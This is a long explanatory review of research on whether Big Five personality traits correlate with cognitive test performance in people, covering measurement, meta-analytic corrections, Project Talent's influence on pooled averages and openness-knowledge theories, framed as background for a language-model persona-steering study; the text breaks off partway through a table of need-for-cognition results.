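# Do personality traits predict cognitive performance in people? The human evidence and its use as a benchmark for language models

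## Personality traits, cognitive tests and how a link between them is measured

Psychologists have asked for about a century whether knowing someone's personality helps predict how well that person reasons. Edward Thorndike, an early builder of mental tests, thought it would, because he believed that good qualities mostly occur together in the same people. Ackerman (2018), in *The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations*, notes that Thorndike offered no data for this. Lorge published the first survey of actual results in 1940. It covered roughly 200 correlations, which ranged from strongly positive to clearly negative, with a median near zero.

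Language model researchers now also want to know whether personality traits predict cognitive performance in people, because they can make a model behave as if it were very open or very anxious, for example, and see whether its test scores change. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such changes with the human pattern, so the comparison depends on describing that pattern accurately.

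### The Big Five

*Of Anchors & Sails*, a book by Stanek and Ones that pools a century of studies on personality and ability, describes personality as enduring tendencies to act, feel, want and think in certain ways across situations. The most widely used scheme, the Big Five, sorts these tendencies into five broad traits. It grew out of studies of the adjectives people use to describe each other. There are other schemes, and some researchers add a sixth trait for honesty and humility, but the Big Five gives the field a common vocabulary.

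| Trait | High scorers tend to be | Its two aspects | Sample questionnaire item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | curious, imaginative, drawn to ideas and art | intellect, openness | "Have a vivid imagination." |
| Conscientiousness | organized, persistent, dutiful | industriousness, orderliness | "Get chores done right away." |
| Extraversion | sociable, assertive, energetic | enthusiasm, assertiveness | "Am the life of the party." |
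| Agreeableness | considerate, trusting, cooperative | compassion, politeness | "Sympathize with others' feelings." |
| Neuroticism | prone to worry, low mood and irritation | volatility, withdrawal | "Get upset easily." |

The sample items come from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection of such statements. Respondents rate how accurately each one describes them, usually on a five-point scale, and the ratings add up to a trait score. Some items are scored in reverse, so agreeing with "Am relaxed most of the time" lowers a neuroticism score.

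Personality traits form a hierarchy, with answers to single items at the bottom. Items whose answers correlate make up a facet, which is a narrow trait such as trust. Facets group into aspects, and each Big Five trait has two aspects. Agreeableness, for example, splits into compassion and politeness, which together cover facets such as cooperation, trust and modesty.

The case for the aspect level comes largely from *Between Facets and Domains* (DeYoung, Quilty and Peterson, 2007). The study used 75 facet scales, 15 for each trait, from two long questionnaires completed by 481 American adults. Factor analysis, a method for finding which scores rise and fall together, showed two overlapping clusters of facets within each trait, although extraversion fit this pattern only when one facet, excitement-seeking, was excluded. Aspects matter for research on ability because a broad trait score can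 conceal differences between the trait's parts. If industriousness went with higher test scores and orderliness with lower ones, conscientiousness as a whole could show no relation to the tests.

"Openness" is the name of both a Big Five trait and one of that trait's two aspects. The openness aspect concerns art and imagination, while the other aspect, intellect, concerns ideas. Used alone, "openness" normally means the whole trait.

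### Self-report and its limits

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people describing themselves. These descriptions are fairly stable. On one short IPIP form, scores a year apart correlate between .62 (agreeableness) and .75 (extraversion), where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. How well they track behaviour is less clear. Kyllonen and Kell (2018), in *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, argue that, strictly speaking, a self-report measures self-concept. They cite correlations of only .29 to .41 between people's ratings of themselves and other people's ratings of them. Observers make mistakes too, so the low agreement isn't due only to errors in self-ratings.

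Self-report questionnaires have some mundane problems. People can lie or fool themselves, and, as *The Intelligent Attitude* points out, one person's 6 on a nine-point scale may be another person's 7 or 8. People also have to judge themselves against somebody, and questionnaires seldom specify whom. In *Effects of Reference Group Instructions on Big Five Trait Scores*, Lenhausen, Bleidorn and Hopwood (2023) tested several comparisons, including people in general, people of the same age, and the respondent's own ideal self. Scores differed little between the groups of other people. Leaving the comparison open, as most questionnaires do, produced slightly higher scores on every trait, which looks like a real but minor flaw.

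A more awkward problem is that some personality items are about ability. On the short IPIP form, agreeing with "Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas" lowers the openness score, and a common fifty-item questionnaire includes "Am quick to understand things" and "Have a rich vocabulary". Kyllonen and Kell turn the American Psychological Association's definition of intelligence into first-person statements, such as "I understand complex ideas", and say that personality psychologists might take some of these for items measuring intellect. A correlation between openness and test scores may therefore partly reflect people accurately reporting their own ability.

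### What cognitive tests measure

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. General mental ability is what those scores have in common. No single task isolates it, so testers give a battery of tasks, which might cover vocabulary, visual puzzles, memory and arithmetic, and use the combined score, such as an IQ, as the estimate. Stanek and Ones estimate that general mental ability accounts for about half of the common variance in broad test batteries, so narrower abilities could account for much of the rest.

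Fluid ability is the ability to reason through new problems that need little learned knowledge. Raven's matrices are the standard example of a fluid ability test. The test-taker sees a pattern of abstract shapes with a piece missing and picks the piece that completes it. Di Blas and De Osti (2025), in *A Multilevel Analysis of Associations Between Children's Coloured Progressive Matrices Performances*, gave a 36-item version to Italian schoolchildren to measure their nonverbal intelligence. Acquired knowledge, which many psychologists call crystallized ability, is what a person has learned. Psychologists can test it with vocabulary questions, such as which of "frank", "sweet" and "early" is closest in meaning to "candid".

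Working memory is the capacity to hold information in mind while doing something with it. In a typical task, the examiner reads out 7, 2, 9, 4 and the test-taker repeats the digits backwards. Processing speed is how fast someone can do simple mental work accurately. In a coding test, people get a key that pairs digits with symbols and fill in as many symbols as they can in two minutes, which is easy enough that their scores differ only because of speed.

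Researchers divide these abilities differently. Ackerman counts working-memory tasks among the usual measures of fluid ability, while Stanek and Ones treat memory as separate. Two papers that report a correlation with "fluid ability" may therefore be based on quite different tests.

### Typical behaviour and maximal performance

Stanek and Ones describe personality as what a person typically does, thinks and feels, and intelligence as what a person is cognitively capable of. Ackerman traces this distinction between typical behaviour and maximal performance to the psychologist Lee Cronbach. A personality questionnaire covers ordinary behaviour across many situations, while a cognitive test measures performance during about an hour of full effort, under fixed rules and a time limit. Ackerman finds it almost inconceivable that an examiner would tell people to answer a cognitive test the way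 they usually behave.

Personality questionnaires ask about typical behavior, while cognitive tests measure maximal performance, and this difference alone is a reason to expect modest correlations. Someone who loves ideas may be no better at matrix puzzles, and someone with a doctorate in engineering may not want to solve equations without a good reason. Strict test conditions also leave little room for a person's preferences to show. Even within a single domain, typical and maximal performance can differ. Kyllonen and Kell cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) in which workers' typical performance correlated only .42 with their maximal performance.

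The distinction is not sharp, however, because knowledge tests partly reflect typical behaviour. People build up vocabulary and general knowledge over years of reading, schooling and conversation. Ackerman therefore predicts that a taste for intellectual activity will relate more strongly to knowledge than to fluid ability.

Differences in effort can also distort the measured link between personality and ability. A test measures someone's maximum performance only if that person tries, and the score in a laboratory study or national survey usually has little consequence for the participant. Kyllonen and Kell call it naive to assume that everyone tries equally hard in these settings. In their model, a test score depends on ability, motivation and personality, including a person's general tendency to make an effort. A dutiful participant may therefore outscore an equally able one who is bored.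 Conscientiousness would then appear to be linked to ability when it is actually linked to effort on the test.

### Reading a correlation

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. To compute it, a researcher first expresses each score as its distance from the average, in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. On a bell-shaped curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. The researcher then multiplies each person's two standardized scores together and averages the products over everyone. If people who score high on one measure mostly score high on the other, and people who score low on one mostly score low on the other, r is positive, up to a limit of 1. If high scores on one go with low scores on the other, r is negative. If there is neither pattern, the positive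 and negative products cancel and r is near zero.

If a trait and a test correlate at r, people one standard deviation above average on the trait should score, on average, r standard deviations above average on the test. IQ scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so for r = .20 the shift is 0.20 × 15 = 3 points. People one standard deviation above the mean on the trait average 103 and people one standard deviation below it average 97, a gap of 6 points.

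Individual IQs vary widely around those averages. Among people with the same trait score, the standard deviation of IQ is 15 × √(1 − r²). For r = .20, that is 14.7, only slightly below the 15 for the whole population. About two-thirds of the people in the group averaging 103 have IQs between 88 and 118.

Another way to interpret r is to convert it into the probability that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher trait score also has the higher IQ. If the scores follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, this probability is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, which is about 56% for r = .20, compared with 50% for r = 0.

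| r | Size label | IQ gap between people one standard deviation above and below the trait mean | Random pairs in which the higher-trait person has the higher IQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| .05 | very small | 1.5 points | 52% |
| .10 | small | 3 points | 53% |
| .20 | medium | 6 points | 56% |
| .30 | large | 9 points | 60% |
| .40 | very large | 12 points | 63% |

The labels come from Funder and Ozer's *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (2019), and Stanek and Ones use them for personality and ability. Funder and Ozer chose them by comparison with familiar effects. The effect of antihistamines on a runny nose is equivalent to r = .11, the tendency of men to weigh more than women is equivalent to .26, and the correlation between height and weight among American adults is .44. The average correlation in social and personality psychology is around .20, and Funder and Ozer suspect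 that even this is too high, because journals prefer to publish larger effects. They think a correlation of .40 or above is probably an overestimate.

Stankov and Lee (2025), in *Non-Cognitive Predictors*, would call correlations up to .20 small rather than medium, and they describe a 3-point IQ shift as substantively small. They and Funder and Ozer agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how to use the number. Much of Funder and Ozer's case for taking small effects seriously is that they add up. For example, batting skill explains very little about a single turn at bat but a great deal about a season of 550. That argument fits vocabulary, which a person builds up over thousands of occasions, better than it fits one sitting of a matrix test. Whether it is called small or medium, a correlation of .20 is a poor guide to which of two people will score higher.

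The size of the IQ gap depends on which correlation is used. Chen and colleagues give about .35 for openness and intelligence in people, which would mean a gap of 10.5 IQ points. Stankov and Lee cite a lower pooled estimate of .20, even though it is already a corrected correlation (ρ), an estimate of what r would be if both measures were free of random error.

Two common ways of presenting r can mislead. One is to square it and report the "variance explained", which turns .20 into 4%. Funder and Ozer illustrate the problem with a game in which a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps each coin that lands heads. The payout correlates .45 with the nickel's result and .89 with the dime's. Squaring gives 20% and 80%, which suggests that the dime matters four times as much, though it is worth only twice as much. The other is a popular display that adds half of r to 50%, giving 60% for r =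 .20, which can overstate the link. Funder and Ozer acknowledge in a footnote that when researchers split continuous scores at the median, adding a third of r is more accurate, giving about 57%.

Because r measures only how well a straight line fits the data, it can also miss a curved relationship. Ackerman suggests that for a trait like extraversion, people in the middle may function best, with lower ability at both extremes. A study of such a trait could report r = 0 even though the trait and the test scores were related. The value of r doesn't identify the cause of a relationship either. It can be the same whether curiosity increases knowledge, knowledge increases curiosity, or a good school increases both.

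Detecting small correlations also requires large samples. Funder and Ozer estimate that 400 people are not quite enough to distinguish r = .10 from zero at the usual 95% level, and that r = .05 requires about 1,500.

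## How large the correlations are and how far they can be trusted

Few single studies have the 1,500 people needed to tell a correlation of .05 from zero, so the best estimates come from pooling many studies. *Of Anchors & Sails*, by Stanek and Ones, pools by far the most data. Of the five broad traits, openness has a moderate positive correlation with general mental ability, neuroticism has a very small negative one, and the other three have average correlations within .02 of zero. Stanek and Ones also claim that many narrower traits outside openness correlate with ability about as strongly as openness does, but much of the support for that claim comes from a single survey of American teenagers.

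### How Stanek and Ones built the pool

They started with 1,945 studies from earlier reviews and meta-analyses and found more in eight other ways. Database searches in English, German, Chinese and Spanish produced over three million hits, which 31 assistants and volunteers screened over five years. The team also checked every article in 20 years of 15 journals, read test manuals page by page, searched military archives, and computed new correlations from the raw data of large surveys.

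*Of Anchors & Sails* excluded children under 12, clinical samples, people's estimates of their own intelligence, and personality ratings by other people, so every correlation compares a self-report questionnaire with an objective test. It also excluded studies that reported only their statistically significant results, which would have inflated the averages. That left 60,690 correlations from 1,325 studies and about two million people.

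Those studies used 2,861 personality scales and 2,388 cognitive tests. Because two scales with the same name can measure different things, Stanek and Ones assigned each scale to one of 79 personality constructs and each test to one of 97 abilities using a catalogue they had published in 2018, rather than the scales' names. They then ran a separate meta-analysis for every pairing with data, 3,543 in all. Each sample counts once within a meta-analysis, so if the same people took two tests of one ability, the team merged the two results. To check their data entry, they compared their records with the database from Ackerman and Heggestad's 1997 meta-analysis, and 98% of the overlapping entries agreed.

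### From raw average to corrected correlation

The first step in each meta-analysis is an average in which every sample counts in proportion to its size:

r̄ = (N₁r₁ + N₂r₂ + …) / (N₁ + N₂ + …)

If one study of 100 people finds r = .30 and another of 900 people finds r = .10, the simple average is .20, but the average weighted by sample size is .12. Weighting makes sense because larger samples give more stable results, but a large enough sample can determine the average almost by itself.

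The second step corrects for unreliability. No questionnaire or test is free of random error: people misread items, guess, or lose concentration. Reliability is the share of the differences in scores that is not random error, and researchers estimate it from how well a test's items agree with one another or how closely scores repeat within a couple of months. Random error blurs any real link between two measures, so the observed correlation is too low. The correction is

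ρ = r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

The average observed correlation between openness and general mental ability is .21. The reliability tables in *Of Anchors & Sails* list averages of .77 for openness scales and .88 for tests of general ability. Correcting the correlation for unreliability in both measures gives ρ = .21 / √(.77 × .88) = .21 / .82 = .26.

Many studies don't report the reliability of their own measures, so Stanek and Ones used typical values, drawn from 216 estimates for openness scales and 134 for general ability tests. The exact values have little effect on ρ, which would be .27 if openness scales had a reliability of only .70.

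The observed correlation of .21 is the right one for predicting a test score from a questionnaire, because actual questionnaire scores contain measurement error. Dividing by .82 also corrects only for random error. It does not correct for openness items that are about ability, or for bored participants who answer both the questionnaire and the test carelessly.

### The five broad traits

These are the results for general mental ability that Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, report for the Big Five:

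| Trait | Samples | People | Observed r | Corrected ρ | 80% credibility interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 368 | 280,446 | .21 | .26 | .11 to .42 |
| Neuroticism | 571 | 403,087 | −.07 | −.08 | −.20 to .04 |
| Extraversion | 502 | 393,929 | −.01 | −.02 | −.14 to .11 |
| Agreeableness | 375 | 329,621 | −.01 | −.01 | −.12 to .09 |
| Conscientiousness | 369 | 345,165 | .01 | .01 | −.11 to .13 |

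If openness and IQ were both measured perfectly, people one standard deviation above the mean on openness would average about 8 IQ points more than people one standard deviation below it. With real measures, the gap is about 6 points. After correcting for measurement error, people low on neuroticism would average 2.4 points more than people high on it, and the gap for each of the other three traits would be less than a point.

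The samples are large enough to leave little doubt about the average correlations. The 90% confidence interval is .25 to .27 for openness and .00 to .02 for conscientiousness. But the correlations differ a good deal from one population or test to another, and these intervals don't measure that variation.

### What to expect from the next study

A credibility interval describes that variation. To calculate it, Stanek and Ones estimate how much the observed correlations would vary through chance and unreliability alone, then remove that part. The 369 samples for conscientiousness average about 935 people each. If they all shared one true correlation, chance would give the observed correlations a standard deviation of roughly .03, but the actual standard deviation is .09. Most of the disagreement between studies of conscientiousness is therefore real, perhaps because they used different questionnaires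 or tests, or studied different kinds of people.

After correction for unreliability, the true correlations have a standard deviation of .09 for conscientiousness and .12 for openness. The 80% credibility interval extends 1.28 standard deviations on each side of the average, so one true correlation in ten should fall below the interval and one in ten above it.

The interval for openness stays above zero. If true correlations follow a bell-shaped curve, only about 2 in 100 settings would have a negative one. A new study of openness should therefore find a positive link, though its size is hard to predict. For neuroticism, the average is negative, but roughly one setting in five would have a true correlation above zero. For conscientiousness, positive and negative correlations would be about equally common. Although its average correlation with ability is only .01, the link may be weakly positive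 in some settings and weakly negative in others.

Results from single new studies will vary more than these intervals suggest, because each study has its own sampling error and imperfect measures. For a study of openness with 200 people, the same figures imply an 80% chance that the observed r will fall between about .06 and .36. Two such studies could therefore report .08 and .34 even if both were done well.

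Some studies find correlations outside these intervals. Colom and Shih Ma (2024), in *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology*, gave 299 Spanish university students nine cognitive tests, a Big Five questionnaire and a symptom checklist. Agreeableness correlated −.24 with general ability, well below the pooled interval of −.12 to .09. Allowing only for sampling error, the true correlation in that group could be anywhere from about −.34 to −.13. The students were 83% female and mostly around 18, and the agreeableness score was a factor extracted from all 23 measures together, not a plain questionnaire score. The study is weak evidence against the pooled average because of these differences and because a tenth of true correlations should lie below −.12 even if that average is correct.

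### How one survey carries several averages

Project Talent, the survey of American high-school students begun in 1960, measured traits narrower than the Big Five. It is therefore absent from the Big Five rows, but it dominates the averages for the narrower traits. Stanek and Ones (2023) repeat the analyses without it in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, which makes it possible to calculate its share of the data. The full average for industriousness (the hard-working side of conscientiousness) covers 383,960 people, of whom 354,546 (92%) come from Project Talent and 29,414 from the other 88 samples combined.

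The two averages also reveal what Project Talent itself found. The observed correlation is .27 with the survey and .10 without it, so the survey's own correlation must be about

(383,960 × .27 − 29,414 × .10) / 354,546 = .28

The pooled correlation of .27 is essentially the Project Talent result, slightly adjusted. If the survey had counted as one ordinary sample among 89, it would have raised the average of .10 by only .002.

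| Narrow trait | Broad trait | ρ with Project Talent | ρ without it | Project Talent's share of people | 80% credibility interval without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industriousness | Conscientiousness | .32 | .13 | 92% | −.11 to .36 |
| Compassion | Agreeableness | .26 | −.01 | 99% | −.18 to .17 |
| Activity | Extraversion | .23 | .09 | 93% | −.04 to .22 |
| Uneven-tempered | Neuroticism | −.29 | −.08 | 89% | −.20 to .03 |
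| Order | Conscientiousness | .17 | −.03 | 91% | −.13 to .07 |

Including the survey changes the result most for compassion. The other 16 samples, with 3,021 people in total, show no link between compassion and ability. The survey adds more than a hundred times as many people, and with it the overall correlation is positive and medium-sized.

Project Talent also distorts the credibility intervals. With it included, the interval for compassion is .24 to .28, which is narrow only because 99% of the weight comes from that one sample, not because different studies agree. *Of Anchors & Sails* calls a correlation "generalizable" when its interval excludes zero. All five traits in the table meet this criterion with Project Talent included, and none does without it.

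### Do traits besides openness matter?

*Of Anchors & Sails* counts 347 correlations of .20 or more between cognitive abilities and traits outside openness, and presents them as evidence against the common view that only openness-related traits are linked to ability. Its leading examples include activity, industriousness and compassion. The University of Minnesota's *Research Brief* also told the public that industrious and compassionate people tend to have better verbal and quantitative knowledge.

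With the Project Talent survey included, five aspects and facets outside openness have a corrected correlation with general mental ability of at least .20 in absolute value: industriousness, compassion, activity, uneven-tempered and test anxiety. When Stanek and Ones leave the survey out, only test anxiety still does, at −.20. The change is even clearer for inductive reasoning (working out the rule behind a set of examples). Its correlation with industriousness falls from .13 to −.04, with compassion from .13 to −.05, and with activity from .14 to −.02.

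The figure of 347 also overstates how much separate evidence there is. A sample can count only once within a meta-analysis, but it can appear in many meta-analyses. If the same students took tests of vocabulary, reading, spelling and science, an unusual result for industriousness would recur in its correlation with each test.

A few traits outside openness do have small to medium correlations with ability, and most of them belong to neuroticism. Depression correlates −.18 with ability across 49 samples (interval −.32 to −.04), none of them from Project Talent. Suspiciousness is similar, at −.17. Test anxiety has the same average correlation with or without Project Talent, although its interval is very wide (−.48 to .07). Internal locus of control, the belief that one's own actions decide what happens, correlates .23 with general ability. The evidence linking hard work, kindness and energy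 to ability is much weaker.

Stanek and Ones noticed the problem and published results with and without the survey. They say in *Of Anchors & Sails* that leaving it out generally made correlations smaller without changing the pattern of conclusions, except for order and industriousness. But the correlation for compassion fell from .26 to −.01, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. They also report the .26 elsewhere in the text without warning readers where it comes from.

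They also tried to explain why the Project Talent correlations were so high. An outside psychologist recomputed the correlations and confirmed them. Some of the cognitive tests had poor reliability, but that would have weakened the correlations. The team found no sign that scores had bunched at the top or bottom of the scales, and other studies of young Americans from the same period found correlations of ordinary size. Their best guess is that effort differed. Industrious students may have tried their hardest because a national study of this kind was rare, while less industrious students saw no personal benefit in doing so. If so, part of the .32 reflects how hard students tried on the tests.

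Effort explains less well why compassionate students also scored higher. In Project Talent, higher test scores correlated with nearly every favourable trait, including sociability and self-esteem. This suggests that something affected all the questionnaire scales together, perhaps a general habit of describing oneself favourably or care in filling in forms. The pooled tables don't contain enough information to tell which.

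Project Talent's sample was close to nationally representative, unlike most of the others, and .28 may be an accurate correlation for industriousness among those students. But it is a poor forecast for other groups, so the values calculated without Project Talent are the safer guide to what a new study would find.

### Earlier pooled estimates

The broad results fit reasonably well with earlier research. Ackerman and Heggestad's meta-analysis found a correlation of .33 between openness and general intelligence. *Is There a "Gifted Personality"?* cites that figure and later estimates of .30 and .25, and gives a range of −.10 to −.15 for neuroticism. The largest pool before this one was Anglim and colleagues' (2022), with 272 studies and 162,636 people. Their corrected correlation for openness was .20, which Stankov and Lee cite. *Of Anchors & Sails* summarizes this earlier research, including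 Anglim and colleagues', as showing moderate links for openness and weak ones for traits such as extraversion.

Pooled estimates for openness run from .20 to .33, with .26 in the middle. Chen and colleagues use a human value of about .35, which is higher than all of them. Stanek and Ones included most of the studies that the earlier teams had pooled, so the agreement among the pooled estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they came from separate studies.

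Estimates for narrower pairings disagree more. Of the 3,543 relations, *Of Anchors & Sails* could compare only 233 with an earlier pooled estimate. Nearly half of these had shifted by .10 or more, and 52 by at least .15. Stanek and Ones conclude that nearly half of the earlier conclusions needed revising, but that follows only if the new estimates are better. The earlier pools were all too small to have included Project Talent's 354,000 students, so for the traits that survey measured, a large shift may be due more to the survey's inclusion than to mistakes in the older work.

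### Which tests count as which ability

The correlation for a trait also varies with the group of tests. Stanek and Ones divide fluid ability into categories that include induction and general sequential reasoning (drawing conclusions step by step from stated rules). They also have a separate category for tests that measure fluid ability as a whole.

| Group of tests | Openness ρ (80% interval) | Conscientiousness ρ (80% interval) |
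| --- | --- | --- |
| General mental ability | .26 (.11 to .42) | .01 (−.11 to .13) |
| Fluid ability as a whole | .09 (.00 to .17) | −.14 (−.28 to .00) |
| Induction | .20 (.04 to .37) | −.05 (−.16 to .05) |
| General sequential reasoning | .31 (.12 to .49) | −.06 (−.15 to .03) |

Fluid ability as a whole correlates with openness at .09. This is strange if induction and sequential reasoning are both parts of fluid ability, because one would then expect a value between .20 and .31. The likely reason is that each test counts in only one category, so the row for fluid ability as a whole does not combine the rows below it. It covers other tests, taken largely by other people, and those differences may affect the correlation more than the kind of reasoning does.

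According to *Of Anchors & Sails*, Kostal's 2018 analysis pooled the correlations among cognitive tests from over 1,000 studies and found that they broadly matched the catalogue's categories. This gives some outside support for the categories as descriptions of the tests, but it doesn't make the samples in each row comparable. The same set of tables gives three correlations between openness and fluid reasoning (.09, .20 and .31), so anyone citing one should say which tests it covers. Conscientiousness is less of a problem because its three correlations with fluid reasoning are all negative and differ only in size.

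### Missing studies

Journals prefer striking results, so pooling only published papers would probably exaggerate the correlations. Stanek and Ones report in *Of Anchors & Sails* that 63% of their correlations come from unpublished sources, many of them newly calculated from raw data, which is a good defence against this bias. Most of the studies also had another purpose, such as predicting job performance or health, and reported the link between personality and ability only as one entry in a large table, so the researchers had little reason to hide a null result.

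The team identified 673 studies that had measured both personality and ability without reporting a correlation, and spent a year writing to the researchers. This added 100 sources but left about 570 outside the pool. In a rough worst case, if all the missing studies had found exactly zero correlation between openness and ability, and they resembled the included studies in size and in how often they measured openness, the observed correlation would fall from .21 to about .15. The true drop is likely to be much smaller, and it could not remove the link.

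Most samples were not chosen for ability, so restricted ranges of scores should have lowered the estimates only slightly.

### Where and when the data come from

The pool covers more than 50 countries, but very unevenly. By the country counts in *Of Anchors & Sails*, 66% of the correlations come from the United States, and 87% come from the United States, Britain, Germany, Canada, Australia and New Zealand combined. China supplies 322 of the 60,690 correlations, India 152, Nigeria 5 and Ethiopia 1.

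A credibility interval reflects only the variation among the studies used to calculate it. The interval for openness, .11 to .42, is a reasonable forecast for another study of American students or British adults. It is much less reliable for rural Ethiopia, where schooling, familiarity with tests and the meaning of the questionnaire items could all differ.

The research behind the 2023 meta-analysis dates from 1925 to 2013, according to Stanek's *Personality Traits and Cognitive Abilities Relations Database*. The meta-analysis therefore includes nothing from the decade before it was published, when much psychological testing moved online. The database is public, so other researchers can add newer studies or check how removing any one sample changes the results.

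### Able applicants and faked answers

Job applicants account for 9% of the correlations in the pool, and they have an obvious reason to give answers that make them look good. The answer an employer wants is easy to guess for some items, such as "Get chores done right away," but harder for others, and applicants also have to avoid exaggerating too much. Applicants with higher cognitive ability may be better at this. If so, ability would correlate positively with conscientiousness scores and negatively with neuroticism scores, even if it were unrelated to the traits themselves.

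Researchers can detect this by comparing applicants with non-applicants. Schilling and colleagues (2021) did so with 66 studies and 46,265 people. Stanek and Ones say in *Of Anchors & Sails* that they couldn't compare those estimates with their own, because Schilling's team had grouped the cognitive tests by content, such as verbal material, rather than by the ability they measure.

Suppose faking raises the correlation between conscientiousness and ability by .15 among applicants. The pooled average would then rise by about .01 if applicants make up 9% of the people, and by about .05 if they make up 30%, which is possible for a given trait because applicant samples can be large. A distortion of either size would be small relative to openness's correlation of .26, but one of .05 would matter for neuroticism, whose corrected correlation is only −.08.

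A separate meta-analysis, *Conscientiousness and Cognitive Abilities* (2023), tested whether the link between conscientiousness and ability differed by type of sample and found no support for a difference. This slightly reduces the concern that faking distorts the pooled average. Applicants in a particular hiring study may still have faked their answers, so a positive correlation between conscientiousness and ability there is less trustworthy than the same result from volunteers.

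## Openness: intellectual curiosity and the growth of knowledge

Openness is the only Big Five trait whose average correlation with general mental ability (.26 after correction) is more than very small, and most of that link comes from the trait's intellectual side. *Of Anchors & Sails* reports a correlation of .26 for intellect, the aspect of openness that concerns ideas. The correlation is .28 for need for cognition, a facet of intellect that means seeking out and enjoying hard thinking, and .40 for the ideas facet, an interest in intellectual questions for their own sake. If personality and ability were measured perfectly, people one standard deviation above the mean on the ideas facet would average 12 IQ points more than people one standard deviation below it, compared with about 8 points for openness as a whole.

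The trait's other aspect covers fantasy (a vivid imagination) and aesthetics (a love of art and beauty). Stanek and Ones call it experiencing, which avoids confusion with openness as a whole. It has a very different pattern of average correlations:

| Kind of test | Intellect side (ρ) | Experiencing side (ρ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning on new problems | .14 to .21 | .01 |
| Visual puzzles | .21 | .00 |
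| Memory | .18 to .20 | .09 |
| Processing speed | .13 | .08 |
| Verbal knowledge | .23 | .28 |
| Mathematical knowledge | .14 | .17 to .18 |

People who score high on experiencing, the imaginative and artistic side of openness, reason no better than others on average, but they seem to know more. The correlations with knowledge should be read with caution, however. The largest correlation for experiencing, .38 with knowledge of the arts and humanities, comes from only three samples totaling 363,385 people, so Project Talent must supply nearly all of those people. The same survey probably raises experiencing's other correlations with knowledge.

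*The Construct Validity of Intellect and Openness as Distinct Aspects of Personality* (Willoughby, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared the two aspects in 477 University of Minnesota students, who each completed a questionnaire and a 16-item ability test. Intellect correlated .24 with test scores, and experiencing correlated −.01. Openness as a whole correlated only .14, because the experiencing half of the score was unrelated to the test.

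Other research finds a less complete split. *Taking another look at intelligence and personality using an eye-tracking approach* (Bardach, Schumacher and colleagues, 2024) cites pooled correlations with fluid ability of .25 for ideas, .15 for readiness to question values and .14 for fantasy. It also reports a study of 182 adults that used personality scores to predict results on a timed fluid ability test. Predictions from the five broad traits accounted for 3.2% of the variance, equivalent to a correlation of about .18, while those from the facets accounted for 7.7%, or about .28. Ideas was among the most useful facets.

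### How curiosity could build knowledge

Raymond Cattell, who first separated fluid ability from acquired knowledge, also tried to explain why the two are correlated. His investment theory, which Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024) summarize in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, holds that people invest their reasoning ability in learning. What they know at any age is the result of years of this investment, which also depends on their interests, time and memory.

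Curious people who enjoy thinking pick harder books and longer arguments, so they spend more hours on demanding material. Making sense of that material takes reasoning, and what they understand and remember becomes knowledge. Over time, small differences in weekly habits can grow into large differences in what people know.

Cattell left open whether the effects of ability and interest add or multiply. Suppose curiosity doubles the hours someone spends learning, and high ability lets them learn 50% more per hour. If the effects multiply, a person with both advantages learns 2 × 1.5 = 3 times as much as a person with neither. If the effects add, that person learns 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 times as much.

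In both versions, curiosity changes how much people practise and read rather than how well they reason, so it should correlate more strongly with acquired knowledge than with fluid ability, as Ackerman also predicted.

Matthias Ziegler and colleagues proposed a different version, the openness-fluid-crystallized-intelligence (OFCI) model. *The Enriching Interplay between Openness and Interest* (2018) describes its mechanisms. Under the environmental enrichment hypothesis, open people seek out stimulating surroundings, which exercise their reasoning and so raise their fluid ability. Fluid ability then lets them turn new experiences into knowledge. Under the environmental success hypothesis, fluid ability also increases openness, because people who reason well succeed at new challenges and come to seek more of them.

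The OFCI model makes a different prediction about knowledge. If openness affects knowledge only through fluid ability, then

r(openness, knowledge) = r(openness, fluid ability) × r(fluid ability, knowledge)

A correlation can't exceed 1, so openness should then correlate no more strongly with knowledge than with fluid ability.

### Words, numbers and reasoning

The average correlations for openness in *Of Anchors & Sails* support Cattell's version for verbal knowledge but not for mathematics. Openness correlates .29 with acquired verbal abilities such as vocabulary, reading comprehension and general information, which is higher than its correlation of .20 with induction. But it correlates only .07 with acquired mathematical abilities and .06 with knowledge of the physical sciences.

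Stanek and Ones suggest that an interest in ideas may be enough to pick up verbal knowledge but not mathematical knowledge. This is plausible, since people learn new words from almost any book, while many learn mathematics only because school requires it. If so, investment theory is more limited, because general curiosity would build only the kinds of knowledge that people acquire in their own time.

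The results for reasoning are just as uneven. Openness correlates only .16 with quantitative reasoning, compared with .29 for verbal knowledge. But it correlates .31 with general sequential reasoning, slightly more than with verbal knowledge, even though sequential reasoning is a fluid ability.

These averages are hard to compare, partly because they come from different groups of people. Intellect correlates .14 with mathematical abilities, and experiencing correlates at least .17. If the same people had taken all the questionnaires and tests, a trait that combined the two aspects equally would correlate at least .15 with mathematics. The average for openness is .07, less than half that, and may have more to do with who took the tests than with openness.

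### The evidence on need for cognition

In *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence*, Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues (2025) ran a more focused test by pooling studies of two very similar traits. Need for cognition is measured with questionnaire items such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". Typical intellectual engagement covers broader habits such as reading. Scores on the two correlate between .78 and .87.

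The team registered its plan before searching for studies, included dissertations and other unpublished work, and accepted only validated performance tests. Many studies had reported several relevant results, which are not independent of one another. The team therefore used a multilevel model, which groups results by sample and by publication, so a study with six tests doesn't count as six separate studies. These are the observed correlations:

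| Ability | People | r | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acquired knowledge | 14,651 | .26 | .23 to .29 |
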